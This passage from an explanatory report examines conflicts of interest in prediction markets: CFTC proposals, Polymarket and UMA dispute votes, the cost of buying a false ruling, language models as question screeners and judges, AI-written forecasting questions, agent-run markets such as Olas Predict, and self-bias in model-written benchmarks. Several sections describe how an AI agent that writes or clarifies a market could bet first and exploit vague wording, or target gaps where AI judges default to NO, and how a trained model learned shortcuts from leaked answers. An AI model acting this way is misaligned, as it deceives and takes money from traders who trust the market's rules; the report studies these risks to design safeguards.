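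In August 2026 the CFTC (2026) published a proposal on such conflicts and took comments until 5 October. The proposal would prohibit firms that trade on their own account from trading on an affiliated exchange, with an exception for market makers. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, so it can profit without knowing the answer. If it buys a share at $0.48 and sells one at $0.52, it earns $0.04 whatever the outcome.

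Willkie's *CFTC Proposes Comprehensive Conflicts of Interest Rules for Vertically Integrated Market Structures* (2026) lists the conditions. The affiliate would have to keep quoting prices for both buying and selling, and could take a one-sided position only in connection with that obligation. An outside body would monitor the affiliate and certify each year that it met the conditions. Before each trading session, the exchange would have to tell traders that the affiliate would be trading. At any price, the exchange would have to fill outsiders' orders first. If the affiliate bids $0.48 at nine o'clock and an outsider bids $0.48 at ten, the next seller trades with the outsider.

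These conditions would reduce the affiliate's advantage but not eliminate it. Outsiders get priority only at the same price, so a firm that knows a contract will settle YES can outbid them by a cent. Market makers also accumulate shares just by quoting prices, which makes it hard to tell whether they are betting. The proposed separation of staff, offices and nonpublic information may be a more useful safeguard against misuse of the rules. The CFTC would treat it as good practice for the exchange's staff not to work for the affiliate as well, so the person who drafts a contract shouldn't also price it.

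### The case for letting creators trade

The CFTC did not impose a flat ban because traders in a new market need someone to trade with. Independent market makers wait to join until a venue has enough trading, but traders won't come until someone is quoting prices. The CFTC thinks an affiliate of the venue can solve this problem. It also thinks the need recurs in prediction markets because they keep listing contracts that are "small, short-lived, and idiosyncratic", a phrase quoted by the trade publication InGame.

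The same argument applies to an individual creator, perhaps more strongly. Someone who opens a market on an obscure scientific result may be the only person willing to quote a price on the first day. If they offer to buy YES at $0.45 and sell it at $0.55, the market has a price, and anyone who knows better can trade against them immediately, though the creator may lose money. Banning creators from trading would leave many such questions with no trading, and creators would need some other reward for writing them. Augur let creators charge a fee on trading, and Manifold has paid them bonuses for attracting traders. Both reward creators for writing popular questions, whether or not the questions are clear.

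Creators also tend to know a lot about their subjects. The economist Robin Hanson, who helped develop prediction markets, has long argued for letting insiders trade in them, because their trades bring private information into the price. If the agent in the Acme example had learned that a public launch was ready, its purchases would have made the price a better forecast for everyone who read the title.

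But the agent knew that the rule counted a preview, so its purchases would have made the price a worse guide to whether Acme would launch the product publicly. A sharp rise might have usefully prompted someone to read the description, but the agent could have pointed out the rule without being paid, by putting "including previews" in the title. The argument from knowledge therefore supports letting creators trade on what they know about the event, but not letting them profit from what they know about the wording.

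An exchange can seldom tell which kind of knowledge is behind a trade. The CFTC's proposal would remove the need to tell by letting an affiliate supply liquidity but forbidding it to bet on its own view, however well informed. This would lose some accuracy, since the affiliate may know something useful about the event. Manifold allows trades based on either kind of knowledge, which is easier to defend when the stakes are play money.

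## Ambiguous rules and disputed settlements

Polymarket's staff write its questions, but outsiders who hold a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide most disputes about the answers by vote. Polymarket adopted this system in 2022. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026), outsourcing disputes supported Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. The system largely separates the people who write the questions from those who judge the answers, but UMA holders may bet on the markets they judge, and Polymarket can still add to a market's rules after trading has begun.

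### From proposal to vote

Suppose the Acme market were on Polymarket and someone thought that Acme's invitations had settled it. According to Polymarket, the process would run like this:

1. A proposer submits an answer, in this case YES, and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market settles, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
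3. If someone challenges it, a new round begins with a new proposal.
4. If someone challenges that proposal too, both sides present evidence on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours.
5. UMA holders vote, which takes about 48 hours.

A dispute takes four to six days. Voters must stake their tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit. Votes stay secret until polling ends, and an answer needs 65% of the vote to win. Stakers who backed the losing answer or didn't vote then forfeit some of their tokens.

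Voters lose tokens for disagreeing with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. A voter who is sure the answer is NO but thinks the largest holders will vote YES can expect to lose tokens by voting honestly. Secrecy makes it harder to copy other people's votes, but voters can find plenty of hints in the debate on Discord.

The bond discourages careless proposals more than dishonest ones. A trader who stands to gain $100,000 from a false settlement would profit on average if the chance that nobody challenged it were above about 0.7%. Large markets are safer than this suggests, because traders on the other side have a strong reason to watch for false proposals.

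Most disputes are more routine than the ones newspapers report. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 1,792 of them (54%), voters decided that someone had proposed an answer too early. They chose YES in 823 cases and NO in 640, and the other 68 ended as "unknown". Early proposals usually seem to come from impatience or a misread deadline. The count includes only the early proposals that voters caught, so it would leave out any they wrongly accepted.

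UMA has tried to reduce these mistakes by restricting who can propose. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a change in August 2025 that lets only approved addresses propose answers, while anyone may still challenge them. (Polymarket still tells users that anyone can propose.)

### Who the voters are

A few holders have much of the voting power and could heavily influence a vote. In July 2025 the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million UMA, roughly 30% of the tokens in an average vote, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. In 2026 Finance Magnates put the ten largest wallets above 50% in most disputes. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

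Some voters also have money on the answer. Miller (2026) reports in *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* that almost 20% of judges have financial ties to outcomes. A tie doesn't show that anyone voted dishonestly, and people who trade in a market may know its rules best. But a voter can easily hide a bet by placing it from another wallet.

A Polymarket spokeswoman said only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. The company's founder, Shayne Coplan, nevertheless called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised fixes. More than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by the time of the Finance Magnates article.

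### What changed in 2026

The main changes in 2026 gave UMA's and Polymarket's staff more control. In July, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited a new contract that connects UMA to the second version of Polymarket's system. Under this contract, UMA's team opens each request for an answer and sets the bond and the length of the challenge window. Administrators can override the bond, the window and the list of approved proposers for a single market. Only an approved resolver can make a result final. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also settle a market directly.

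These controls could prevent careless proposals and rescue markets that get stuck, but they also require traders to trust more insiders. The audit assumed that all these insiders would act honestly, so it didn't examine what an insider who had bet on the market could do.

Polymarket can also clarify a market's rules after trading begins, by publishing "Additional context" that voters should take into account. A clarification must not change the question's fundamental intent. UMA's new contract keeps a permanent log of these updates, and Polymarket now lets programs retrieve them. A trading agent that reads the rules only when it places its bet could miss a clarification that determines how the market settles.

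Polymarket's new system collects results from several approved reporting modules, so it could add other judges alongside UMA. But markets still reach final review the old way, through two challenges. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a market on activity in wallets thought to belong to bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. It reached final review in December after traders challenged two YES proposals.

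### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025 people traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The two governments had not reached a qualifying agreement when someone proposed settling the market as YES. Other users challenged the proposal, but the UMA vote went to YES and the market paid out. The governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

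The main problem was that the judge settled the market too early, not how the question was worded. Traders could have argued about whether a verbal promise counts as agreeing, but Liu and colleagues think the public evidence clearly showed that there was no qualifying agreement yet and that the market was not ready to settle.

According to news reports at the time, one holder cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. That is well short of 65%, so if the reports were right, many other voters must have chosen YES too. Some may have believed a deal was nearly complete. Others may have expected YES to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for losing, which requires no collusion. Evidence that the YES voters also held YES shares would make the case for manipulation much stronger.

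Polymarket called the vote an unprecedented governance attack but refused to refund the losing traders. It promised new systems and monitoring to prevent a repeat.

### Zelensky's suit

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn military-style clothing in public since Russia's invasion in 2022. Polymarket users could bet on whether he would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. A consensus of credible reporting would settle the question. On 24 June he arrived at a NATO summit in a black jacket, a collared shirt and matching-coloured trousers, without a tie.

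DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* describes both sides' arguments. YES traders pointed out that most outlets covering the event had called the outfit a suit. They argued that the rule depended on what the media believed, so the voters' own views of the outfit were irrelevant. NO traders said that the jacket was too stylised to be a suit. They also had a precedent in an earlier market, where UMA had ruled that a similar outfit from May was not a suit.

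A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

The market settled as NO after nine days and several disputes, although YES had been proposed earlier. By then its trading volume had reached $242 million. More than 57% of that, or about $138 million, came in the six days after the market should have settled, according to The Defiant. People already knew what Zelensky had worn in June, so these traders were mostly betting on how the vote would go.

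The wording is largely to blame, because the author named a source without saying whether the source's choice of words was binding. A newspaper may call an outfit a "suit" without considering whether it is one. The author could have avoided the ambiguity by defining a suit, for example as a matching jacket and trousers, or by stating that the word used by most outlets on a given list would decide the market.

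The voters' conduct is harder to judge. If most outlets called it a suit, a NO vote is hard to reconcile with the source the rule named. But an honest voter could have followed the earlier ruling, especially since traders may have relied on it. Losing traders accused large UMA holders of manipulating the vote, though The Defiant noted there was no proof.

UMA's co-founder and chief executive, Hart Lambur, said he had seen no evidence of collusion and called the accusations meritless. He argued that UMA holders want their token to rise in value, and that it would become worthless if people thought the system was broken. Whether this incentive is strong enough to prevent a false ruling depends on how much holders could win from one.

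### Strategy's bitcoin sale

In a $175.2 million Polymarket market, traders bet on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any of its large bitcoin reserve by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin before the deadline, and a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed the sale after the deadline. Polymarket then published a clarification of the rules, and the market settled NO. Cross reports in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* that one trader said he had lost $500,000.

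The dispute was over whether a sale counted if it happened before the deadline but became public only afterwards. A reasonable argument for excluding such sales is that a market can't close on time if a later filing might change the answer. But the author could have included that rule from the start, for example by writing "A sale counts only if Strategy discloses it by 31 May."

Polymarket tells UMA voters to consider its clarifications, so voters who followed this one were following the process. Polymarket, as the question's author, took the decisive step by issuing the clarification. It may have thought it was only explaining what the question had always meant, but it chose between two readings when it already knew which traders would be paid under each.

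An agent that could clarify the rules of a market it had bet on would have much the same advantage as one that judges its own market. It could bet first and decide how to interpret the rules later, even if it hadn't planned to do so when it wrote the question.

Traders sued Polymarket over the ruling in July 2026. That month, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation.

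Similar gaps keep turning up in other markets. In June 2026 traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement with Iran met a rule requiring a "permanent" peace deal. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that they had bet $345 million on that market. *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes a dispute that closely resembled the Acme example, over whether Polymarket's US platform would go live by the end of 2025. The company opened it to a small group of testers in November, and traders couldn't agree on whether that counted. Polymarket controlled both the wording and the launch, so it helped to have someone else vote on the answer.

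### How much stake a vote needs

Liu and colleagues worked out that buying a false ruling is unprofitable if the stake needed to control the vote is at least as large as the gain from the false outcome. This holds only if voters lose that stake for a false ruling. If controlling the vote takes 65% of the total stake behind a market, that total must be at least the possible gain divided by 0.65.

Suppose traders can bet on whether a bill will pass by Friday. The bill fails, and YES shares fall to $0.03. Some of the voters who will settle the market buy a million of these shares for $30,000. An honest ruling would make the shares worthless, but a false YES ruling would pay $1 million, a gain of $970,000.

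If the voters on this market have staked $1 million in total, the group needs $650,000 to control the result. Even if it loses all $650,000 as a penalty, it is still $320,000 ahead. If the total stake is about $1.49 million, the group needs $970,000, and losing that would cancel the profit. Buying so many shares would also push up their price and reduce the gain somewhat. Liu and colleagues use open interest, the value of the positions still open in the market, as an estimate of the most an attacker could gain.

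UMA doesn't impose this penalty on a false majority, because it counts the group that wins the vote as correct and takes tokens from the honest minority instead. The main deterrent left is the one Lambur described, a fall in the token's value. If the group in the example owned $10 million of UMA, the attack would be profitable unless it lowered the token's price by about 10%. Liu and colleagues point out that a fall in price isn't tied to the gain from a particular market and doesn't compensate the traders who lost.

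Critics of the suit ruling compared UMA's total market value, then about $95 million, with the market's $242 million in trading volume. The comparison is misleading because it can overstate both what an attacker would gain and what the attack would cost. Trading volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so it can far exceed the possible gain at settlement. An attacker needs only 65% of the tokens that take part in the vote, which may be worth much less than $95 million.

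Liu and colleagues made a better comparison with data on 3,029 challenged markets. In 24 of them, under 1%, the required stake exceeded everything UMA's voters had available, but these are the markets where a false ruling could be worth the most. The dollar value of the voters' stake has also declined since 2025. At some of the dates the researchers examined, it was less than the about $7.7 million needed to secure a $5 million market.

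### A second review

The researchers propose adding a second tier of judges above the token vote. When someone challenges an answer, their system estimates the possible gain, calculates the required stake and offers voters a reward for checking the evidence. The vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough stake. The market pays out as soon as the vote is decided, but the stake behind the winning answer remains locked for a while. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds the vote false, the settlement stands, but the voters who supported it lose their stake, which goes towards compensating the affected traders.

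Voters can use the same stake to back several markets, so the system also has to guard against simultaneous attacks. Otherwise, a voter with $1 million might back two markets that each offered a gain of $600,000, corrupt both, and lose $1 million to make $1.2 million. The system would make one of these markets wait for a later round. If a market is too large for all the available stake to cover, it goes directly to the reviewer.

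To estimate the cost, Liu and colleagues simulated the rewards needed to persuade enough voters to take part. They assumed that checking the evidence costs each voter an average of $0.20 with AI help, $1 for about five minutes of human work, or $4 for about 20 minutes. They also simulated a more cautious version for rounds in which voters judge several markets.

| Average cost of checking, per voter | Reward sufficient for 99% of single markets | Reward sufficient for 99% of batches |
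|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | About $20 | About $200 |
| $1 | About $120 | About $1,000 |
| $4 | About $480 | About $4,000 |

For single markets, even the highest figure is less than one forfeited $750 bond. But the rewards are this low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake needed. This makes the vote cheap to secure against bribery, but it doesn't make the vote more representative.

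The guarantee also depends on someone appealing every false result and on the reviewer getting every appeal right. This effectively moves final authority from the token holders back to a trusted party, as on Kalshi, though that party has to review far fewer cases.

More stake could have made the Ukraine ruling too expensive to buy, if anyone did buy it. It wouldn't have helped much in the disputes over the suit and Strategy's sale. Liu and colleagues assume that every market has one correct answer that voters can check, and they cite both disputes as cases outside their model. If two readings of a rule are reasonable, a reviewer can't fairly take a voter's stake for choosing one of them. An agent looking for an unearned payout might therefore prefer a vague rule to a corrupt vote. For such markets, the researchers advise fixing the wording before settlement, with explicit sources, cutoff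 times and rules for edge cases.

### Language models as screeners and judges

Checking every rule by hand would be expensive, so an exchange might ask a language model to find the bad ones before trading starts. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* suggests that bad rules are hard to identify from the text alone. Its researchers collected 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025, of which 558 (about 0.4%) were disputed. The disputed events had roughly $972 million in trading volume.

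Four models were given twelve examples, then asked to predict which of 1,098 other events had led to a dispute. Half of those events had, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The models received only the rules and timestamps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57% accuracy, followed by DeepSeek V3.1 with 54%. Qwen Max scored 47% and GPT-4o 40%, both worse than guessing.

Claude's result looks weaker still at the real rate of disputes. It flagged 34% of the disputed events and about 20% of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 28,000 of all 140,582 events, and only 189 of those would lead to a dispute. An exchange could not rewrite that many rules by hand for so little benefit. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

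The researchers conclude that the clarity of the wording isn't decisive in whether an event is disputed. That may be true of disputes in general, since many come from proposals made too early. But a vague rule leads to a dispute only if something happens that the rule doesn't clearly cover. If Zelensky had worn military clothing throughout June, nobody would have argued about the meaning of "suit", though the rule would have been just as vague. Testing whether models can predict disputes therefore doesn't establish whether they can find ambiguities.

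An exchange could ask the model for plausible events that two careful readers would settle differently, which would be more useful than asking whether a market will be disputed. For the Strategy market, a good list would include a sale made in May but disclosed in June. The author could then add a sentence to cover each case. Someone other than the author should run this check, because an author with a bet on the market could use the same list to decide which gaps to leave open.

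Once a dispute had begun, the models did much better at predicting how UMA would rule. The researchers gave five models web search and told them to use only information from before the ruling. Each model judged 259 disputed markets three times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its prediction. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 232 cases, or 89.6%, and Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within four cases of that. GPT-4o agreed in 203 cases, and a version of it built for search agreed in 185.

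These figures measure agreement with UMA's rulings, which can be mistaken. On the Ukraine market, a model that correctly said there was no deal yet would have been marked wrong. A model could also match UMA without understanding the rule, for instance by reading the market price, which often moves towards the expected ruling while people vote. The paper gives no score for always choosing the more common ruling, so it is hard to tell how impressive 89.6% is.

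Consistency doesn't make a judge accurate either. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of the cases, but a model that always misreads a word the same way would be just as consistent. An independent panel could measure accuracy by deciding the 27 cases in which DeepSeek and UMA disagreed. It should also review some of the cases in which they agreed, since both could have made the same mistake.

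## Forecasting questions written, answered and settled by AI

The models that matched up to 89.6% of UMA's rulings judged questions written by people. Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, had AI agents write the 1,499 questions mentioned earlier, forecast the answers and settle the questions. The researchers also measured how often the agents made mistakes in writing and settling questions, which makes it possible to estimate how much such mistakes could distort a ranking of forecasters.

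### From a news story to a settled question

The system starts from a seed, a text that suggests a subject. The researchers used 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large American companies. Without seeds, models tended to repeat themselves or to propose topics too broad to settle. The system then works in five steps:

1. An agent researches each seed on the web and proposes up to seven proto-questions, which have a subject but no exact rule. The 2,500 seeds produced 14,073 of them.
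2. Another agent adds background and resolution criteria. Its instructions are to define every key term, name a source that will exist on the closing date, and set any numerical threshold where the outcome is most uncertain.
3. Three verifier agents rate the question. To pass, it must get "great" for quality and for clarity, and "very certainly yes" for whether an AI agent could settle it. A fourth agent makes a forecast to identify trivial questions, but it found so few that the researchers kept them.
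4. A program groups similar questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 picks out the duplicates.
5. After the closing date, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro search the web and settle each question. If they disagree, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 acts as tiebreaker.

About 11% of the questions remained after the third and fourth steps. One was whether US regulators would approve a particular eye drug by 31 December 2025. The agents wrote the questions around the start of October 2025 and settled them in January 2026.

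Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the five forecasting models, also served as the three main judges. It can't have written the questions, because Google released it after they were finished. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote them. GPT-5 was already available, so it may have written questions that it later answered.

### How often the system was wrong

An expert forecaster checked the settlements by settling 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The system had made four mistakes: one wrong YES, one wrong NO, and two answers to questions that it should have cancelled. It had correctly cancelled one other question. Two of the three questions that needed cancelling named a source that didn't publish the required data. The third couldn't be settled because a US government shutdown stopped the data collection, which wasn't the question writer's fault.

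From this sample, the researchers estimate that 4.9% of settlements were wrong and 3.9% of questions needed cancelling. Because they checked only 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8% for wrong settlements and from 1.1% to 8.4% for questions that needed cancelling. Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, has cancelled about 8% of them.

That comparison may make the AI author look better than it is. When outside forecasters read 149 of the questions, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, about twice the estimated cancellation rate. Both figures can be right, since a vague rule doesn't always cause problems. The higher figure is more relevant for someone worried about authors who exploit ambiguity.

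The judges also shared some weaknesses. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, and on their own they would have cancelled none of the 1,499. All five cancellations came from Claude, which saw only the disputed questions and so could not catch a mistake that all three Gemini agents made. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The answer was in a searchable database, but the Gemini agents got it wrong, apparently because they took a lack of search results to mean that nothing had happened.

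### What wrong settlements do to a ranking

Suppose a share *e* of YES/NO settlements is wrong, at random. Forecaster A has a true lead *L* over forecaster B, meaning that A's average Brier score would be lower by *L* if every settlement were right. The lead that the evaluator can expect to see is

(1 − 2*e*)*L* + 2*e*(*C*<sub>A</sub> − *C*<sub>B</sub>),

where *C* is a forecaster's average value of *f*(1 − *f*), and *f* is the forecast. *C* measures caution: it is highest for someone who always says 50%, and zero for someone who only ever says 0% or 100%.

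If Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are equally cautious, random settlement errors only shrink Gemini's lead. If 5% of settlements are wrong, the lead shrinks by a tenth, so the measured lead of 0.015 would reflect a true lead of about 0.017.

Random settlement errors can reverse the ranking of two forecasters when one is bolder than the other. For events with a 99% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 99% should beat one who says 95%. But if 5% of settlements are wrong, only about 94% of these events are recorded as YES, and the forecaster who said 95% scores better.

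Settlement errors do more damage when they match the forecasting model's mistakes. Suppose the judge and one forecaster run on the same model and misread a question the same way. That forecaster puts 90% on the wrong answer, while its rival puts 70% on the right one. A correct settlement would give them scores of 0.81 and 0.09. The wrong settlement gives them 0.01 and 0.49, which shifts the gap between them by 1.20. Over 1,499 questions, 19 such mistakes would be enough to create Gemini 3 Pro's entire lead over GPT-5.

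This seems unlikely to have happened. The hand check found two wrong YES/NO answers in 100, which suggests about 30 in the full set, and roughly two-thirds of those would have had to favour Gemini this strongly. Gemini 3 Pro also based its forecasts on research that GPT-5 had done, so it had less opportunity to repeat the judges' search mistakes. But the published statistics can't rule it out. Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 random resamples of the questions, so its lead didn't depend on a lucky draw, but every resample used the same settlements, including any wrong ones.

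A better check would be to have people settle the 100 questions on which the two models' forecasts differed most, which would take about 22 hours at 13 minutes each. If Gemini's lead shrank, the cause could be an unintended bias, much like the self-bias of models tested on benchmarks they wrote.

A forecaster can also gain an advantage from the question writer's habits. Bosse and colleagues noticed that many questions asked whether a large institution would, within about three months, do something it had announced, and that the answer was almost always NO. The forecasting models don't seem to have exploited this pattern, since their average forecasts were between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the questions resolved YES. A model trained on thousands of questions by the same writer might well learn to exploit it.

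### Questions written after the event

Waiting three months for answers is slow, so many researchers write questions about events that have already happened but that the model being tested hasn't learned about. The question writer then works from an article that contains the answer and can easily reveal it in the question.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek V3 write up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer, and then picked the best question from each article. Although the instructions forbade it, over 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer word for word. For example, a question about who would become Ukraine's prime minister might name that person in its background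 note. Llama's rewriting fixed about 90% of these cases, and the researchers removed the rest using a simple text search.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaked answers made it better, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more. The researchers suggest that the first model learned a shortcut, perhaps simply looking for the answer in the question. If so, it learned in training to exploit flaws in the questions, without either the question writer or the forecaster intending it.

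An article still influences what the question writer asks after the answer is removed from the text. Paleka and colleagues point out that news mostly covers things that happened. If a company closes in early 2025, a question writer working from later news is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn, although a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question. Their weak classifier, a small language model from 2021, also reached up to 80% accuracy on four-option questions without any articles to read, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers generated new questions with a more recent model and better instructions, the classifier still reached 55%.

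The earlier paper *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tried to fix the problem with a prompt telling the question writer to give no sign that an article had informed the question. That may remove clues from the wording, but it can't make the writer choose questions that someone without the article would have asked. The project also added copies of questions, altered so that they resolved the other way. Paleka and colleagues found that this kind of fix still left questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

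Even questions that people wrote beforehand can leak their answers if the evaluator keeps only those that have already resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and an evaluator uses the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test date can work out that the answer must be NO. Questions about open-ended events, such as a civil war before 2036, have the opposite bias, because only a YES could have settled them by 2025. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) reports this second pattern in data from Metaculus. Evaluators can avoid both biases by using only questions for which either answer could be known by the test date. Bosse and colleagues' questions largely meet this standard, because they all closed before the agents settled them.

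Forecasters can also find the answer through web search, whoever wrote the question. In *LEAF* (2026), one article published after the supposed forecast date moved Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecast from 0% to 92%. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that pages with strong leaks cut a model's Brier score from 0.24 to 0.108. The damage depends on how well the evaluator filters the results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports no material effect on its ForecastBench score, even when its researchers replaced every suspect forecast with 50%.

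### Do several AI judges help?

Several AI judges might correct one another's mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already settled, counting a model as right when its answer matched the exchange's. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model (GPT-5 Nano in the text, GPT-4o in the results tables) received the same web documents for each question. In one arrangement, the models answered separately and then voted. In the other, each model also received the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

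| Method | Agreement with Kalshi |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.2% |
| Separate answers, majority vote | 82.9% |
| Separate answers, vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.1% |

Always answering NO would have been right 59% of the time.

Voting helped so little because the models made many of the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three models gave the same wrong answer to about 114 questions, more than half of the majority vote's errors.

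Some of these shared errors resemble the one about the sanctions list. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but the ten documents were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered NO because they had no report of the index passing that level. An author who knew that AI judges tend to answer NO when they have no report of an event could ask about events that get little coverage online, and then buy NO.

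Kota blames the poor result after discussion on confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the paper's figures don't support this. After seeing one another's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two correct answers. They must therefore have been about five to seven points less accurate than the same models working alone before any discussion, perhaps because of a difference in the prompts or in how the two tests ran. The experiment doesn't show that discussion harms AI judges, though it gives no sign that discussion helps them.

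Disagreement between the models was more useful as a warning. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. On 47% of the questions, all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median, and they were right on 97.9% of these. An exchange could settle those automatically and send the rest to people. Accuracy also varied by subject, so an author who chooses the subject also influences how reliable the judge will be. It ranged from 93% on sports to 58% on questions about companies, which would include the Acme market.

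### Markets that agents create for other agents

Olas Predict, whose agents create, trade on and close markets, is the largest working example. Its trading agent has run since 2023 on Omen, a prediction market on the Gnosis blockchain. Olas counts 10 million of the system's 13 million transactions as between agents.

People still have a role in the system, although Olas says it eliminates human participation. In the first stage, Valory's *Market creator* software uses a language model to propose questions from news headlines, people approve or reject them, and the software opens and funds the approved markets. Trading agents then pay other agents, called Mechs, for a probability and bet accordingly. At the end, Valory's *Market Resolver* (2026) gets the outcome from a Mech and posts it as the answer. It also challenges answers posted by others when they differ from its Mech's. Traders and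 the resolver may therefore rely on the same AI model, in which case a trader could learn how the resolver is likely to interpret a question before betting on it.

The market creator has a stake in the outcome even if it never places a bet. On Omen, traders buy shares from a pool that the creator funds. Suppose the creator puts in 10 xDAI (about $10 in cryptocurrency), the per-market amount given in Olas' *Coding Clairvoyance* for a programming contest. The pool then holds 10 YES and 10 NO shares. A trader spends 5 xDAI on YES and, ignoring fees, receives 8.33 shares, leaving the pool with 6.67 YES and 15 NO. If the creator withdraws its shares at that point, it will gain 5 xDAI on a NO settlement or lose 3.33 on a YES. Valory describes the software that posts the answer as a sibling of the software that created the market.

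Other people can contest that answer by posting twice the previous bond. By default, Valory's resolver starts at 0.01 xDAI and never posts more than 0.04. An opponent can outbid it with a bond of at most 0.08 xDAI, about eight cents, and gets the money back if the opponent's answer stands. Someone else could still post a higher bond, and operators can change these limits, but the default settings offer little protection against anyone who could win a few dollars from a false answer.

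Olas's description of the system contains no rule against one operator running the creator, the trader and the resolver. Valory's *Prediction Markets* demo, archived in May 2025, let one user start a creator and a trader with a single script. The demo recommended giving each its own blockchain address, which means other traders might not realise that one person ran both. The resolver's code is public too, and whoever runs it chooses which market creators to watch and whose answers to trust.

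Several prototypes also combine the roles. Chainlink says that in AgentBet, Gemini also works out trading strategies for the agents that bet on its markets. Atanasyan's *OpenPredict* has Claude write and settle markets on which other agents pay to make predictions. AgentMarket keeps the roles apart and, according to ETHGlobal, requires judges to provide a signature proving which model did their research. The signature doesn't show whether the judge's owner has also bet on the market.

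There appears to be no documented case of an AI author manipulating a market on Olas Predict or in any of these prototypes. This is only weak evidence that agents behave honestly there, because the markets are small, so manipulators have little to gain and investigators have little reason to look. Transactions on the Gnosis blockchain are public, so a researcher could check whether the accounts that fund market creators also fund the traders and judges in the same markets.

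## Benchmarks written by the model they test

Nobody yet knows how much the agents on Olas Predict gain from questions that related agents wrote, because no one has tested them on comparable questions from an unrelated source. With benchmarks, researchers can make that comparison by also giving the model that wrote the benchmark a test written by people.

### How much a model gains from its own test

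Yuan and colleagues start by dividing a model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. This relative accuracy allows for some tests being harder than others. They then define

self-bias = relative accuracy on the model's own benchmark − relative accuracy on a human-written benchmark.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a human-written test and the reference models also average 60%, so its relative accuracy is 1. On a test it wrote, it scores 77% while the others average 70%, which makes its relative accuracy 1.1 and its self-bias 0.1. Of the 17 points it gained, 10 came from the test being easier for everyone and 7 from the model having written it.

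The seven models in the study, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Bias of that size would raise a score of 60% by about six points in mathematics and three and a half in language understanding.

Some models had probably seen the human-written test questions in training, so those tests were not a fully neutral standard. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. These models score too high on the human-written tests, which makes their self-bias look too small and, because the scores are relative, makes the other models' self-bias look too large. The two errors partly cancel in the averages, which are therefore more reliable than the figures for individual models.

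### Why shared mistakes raise the score

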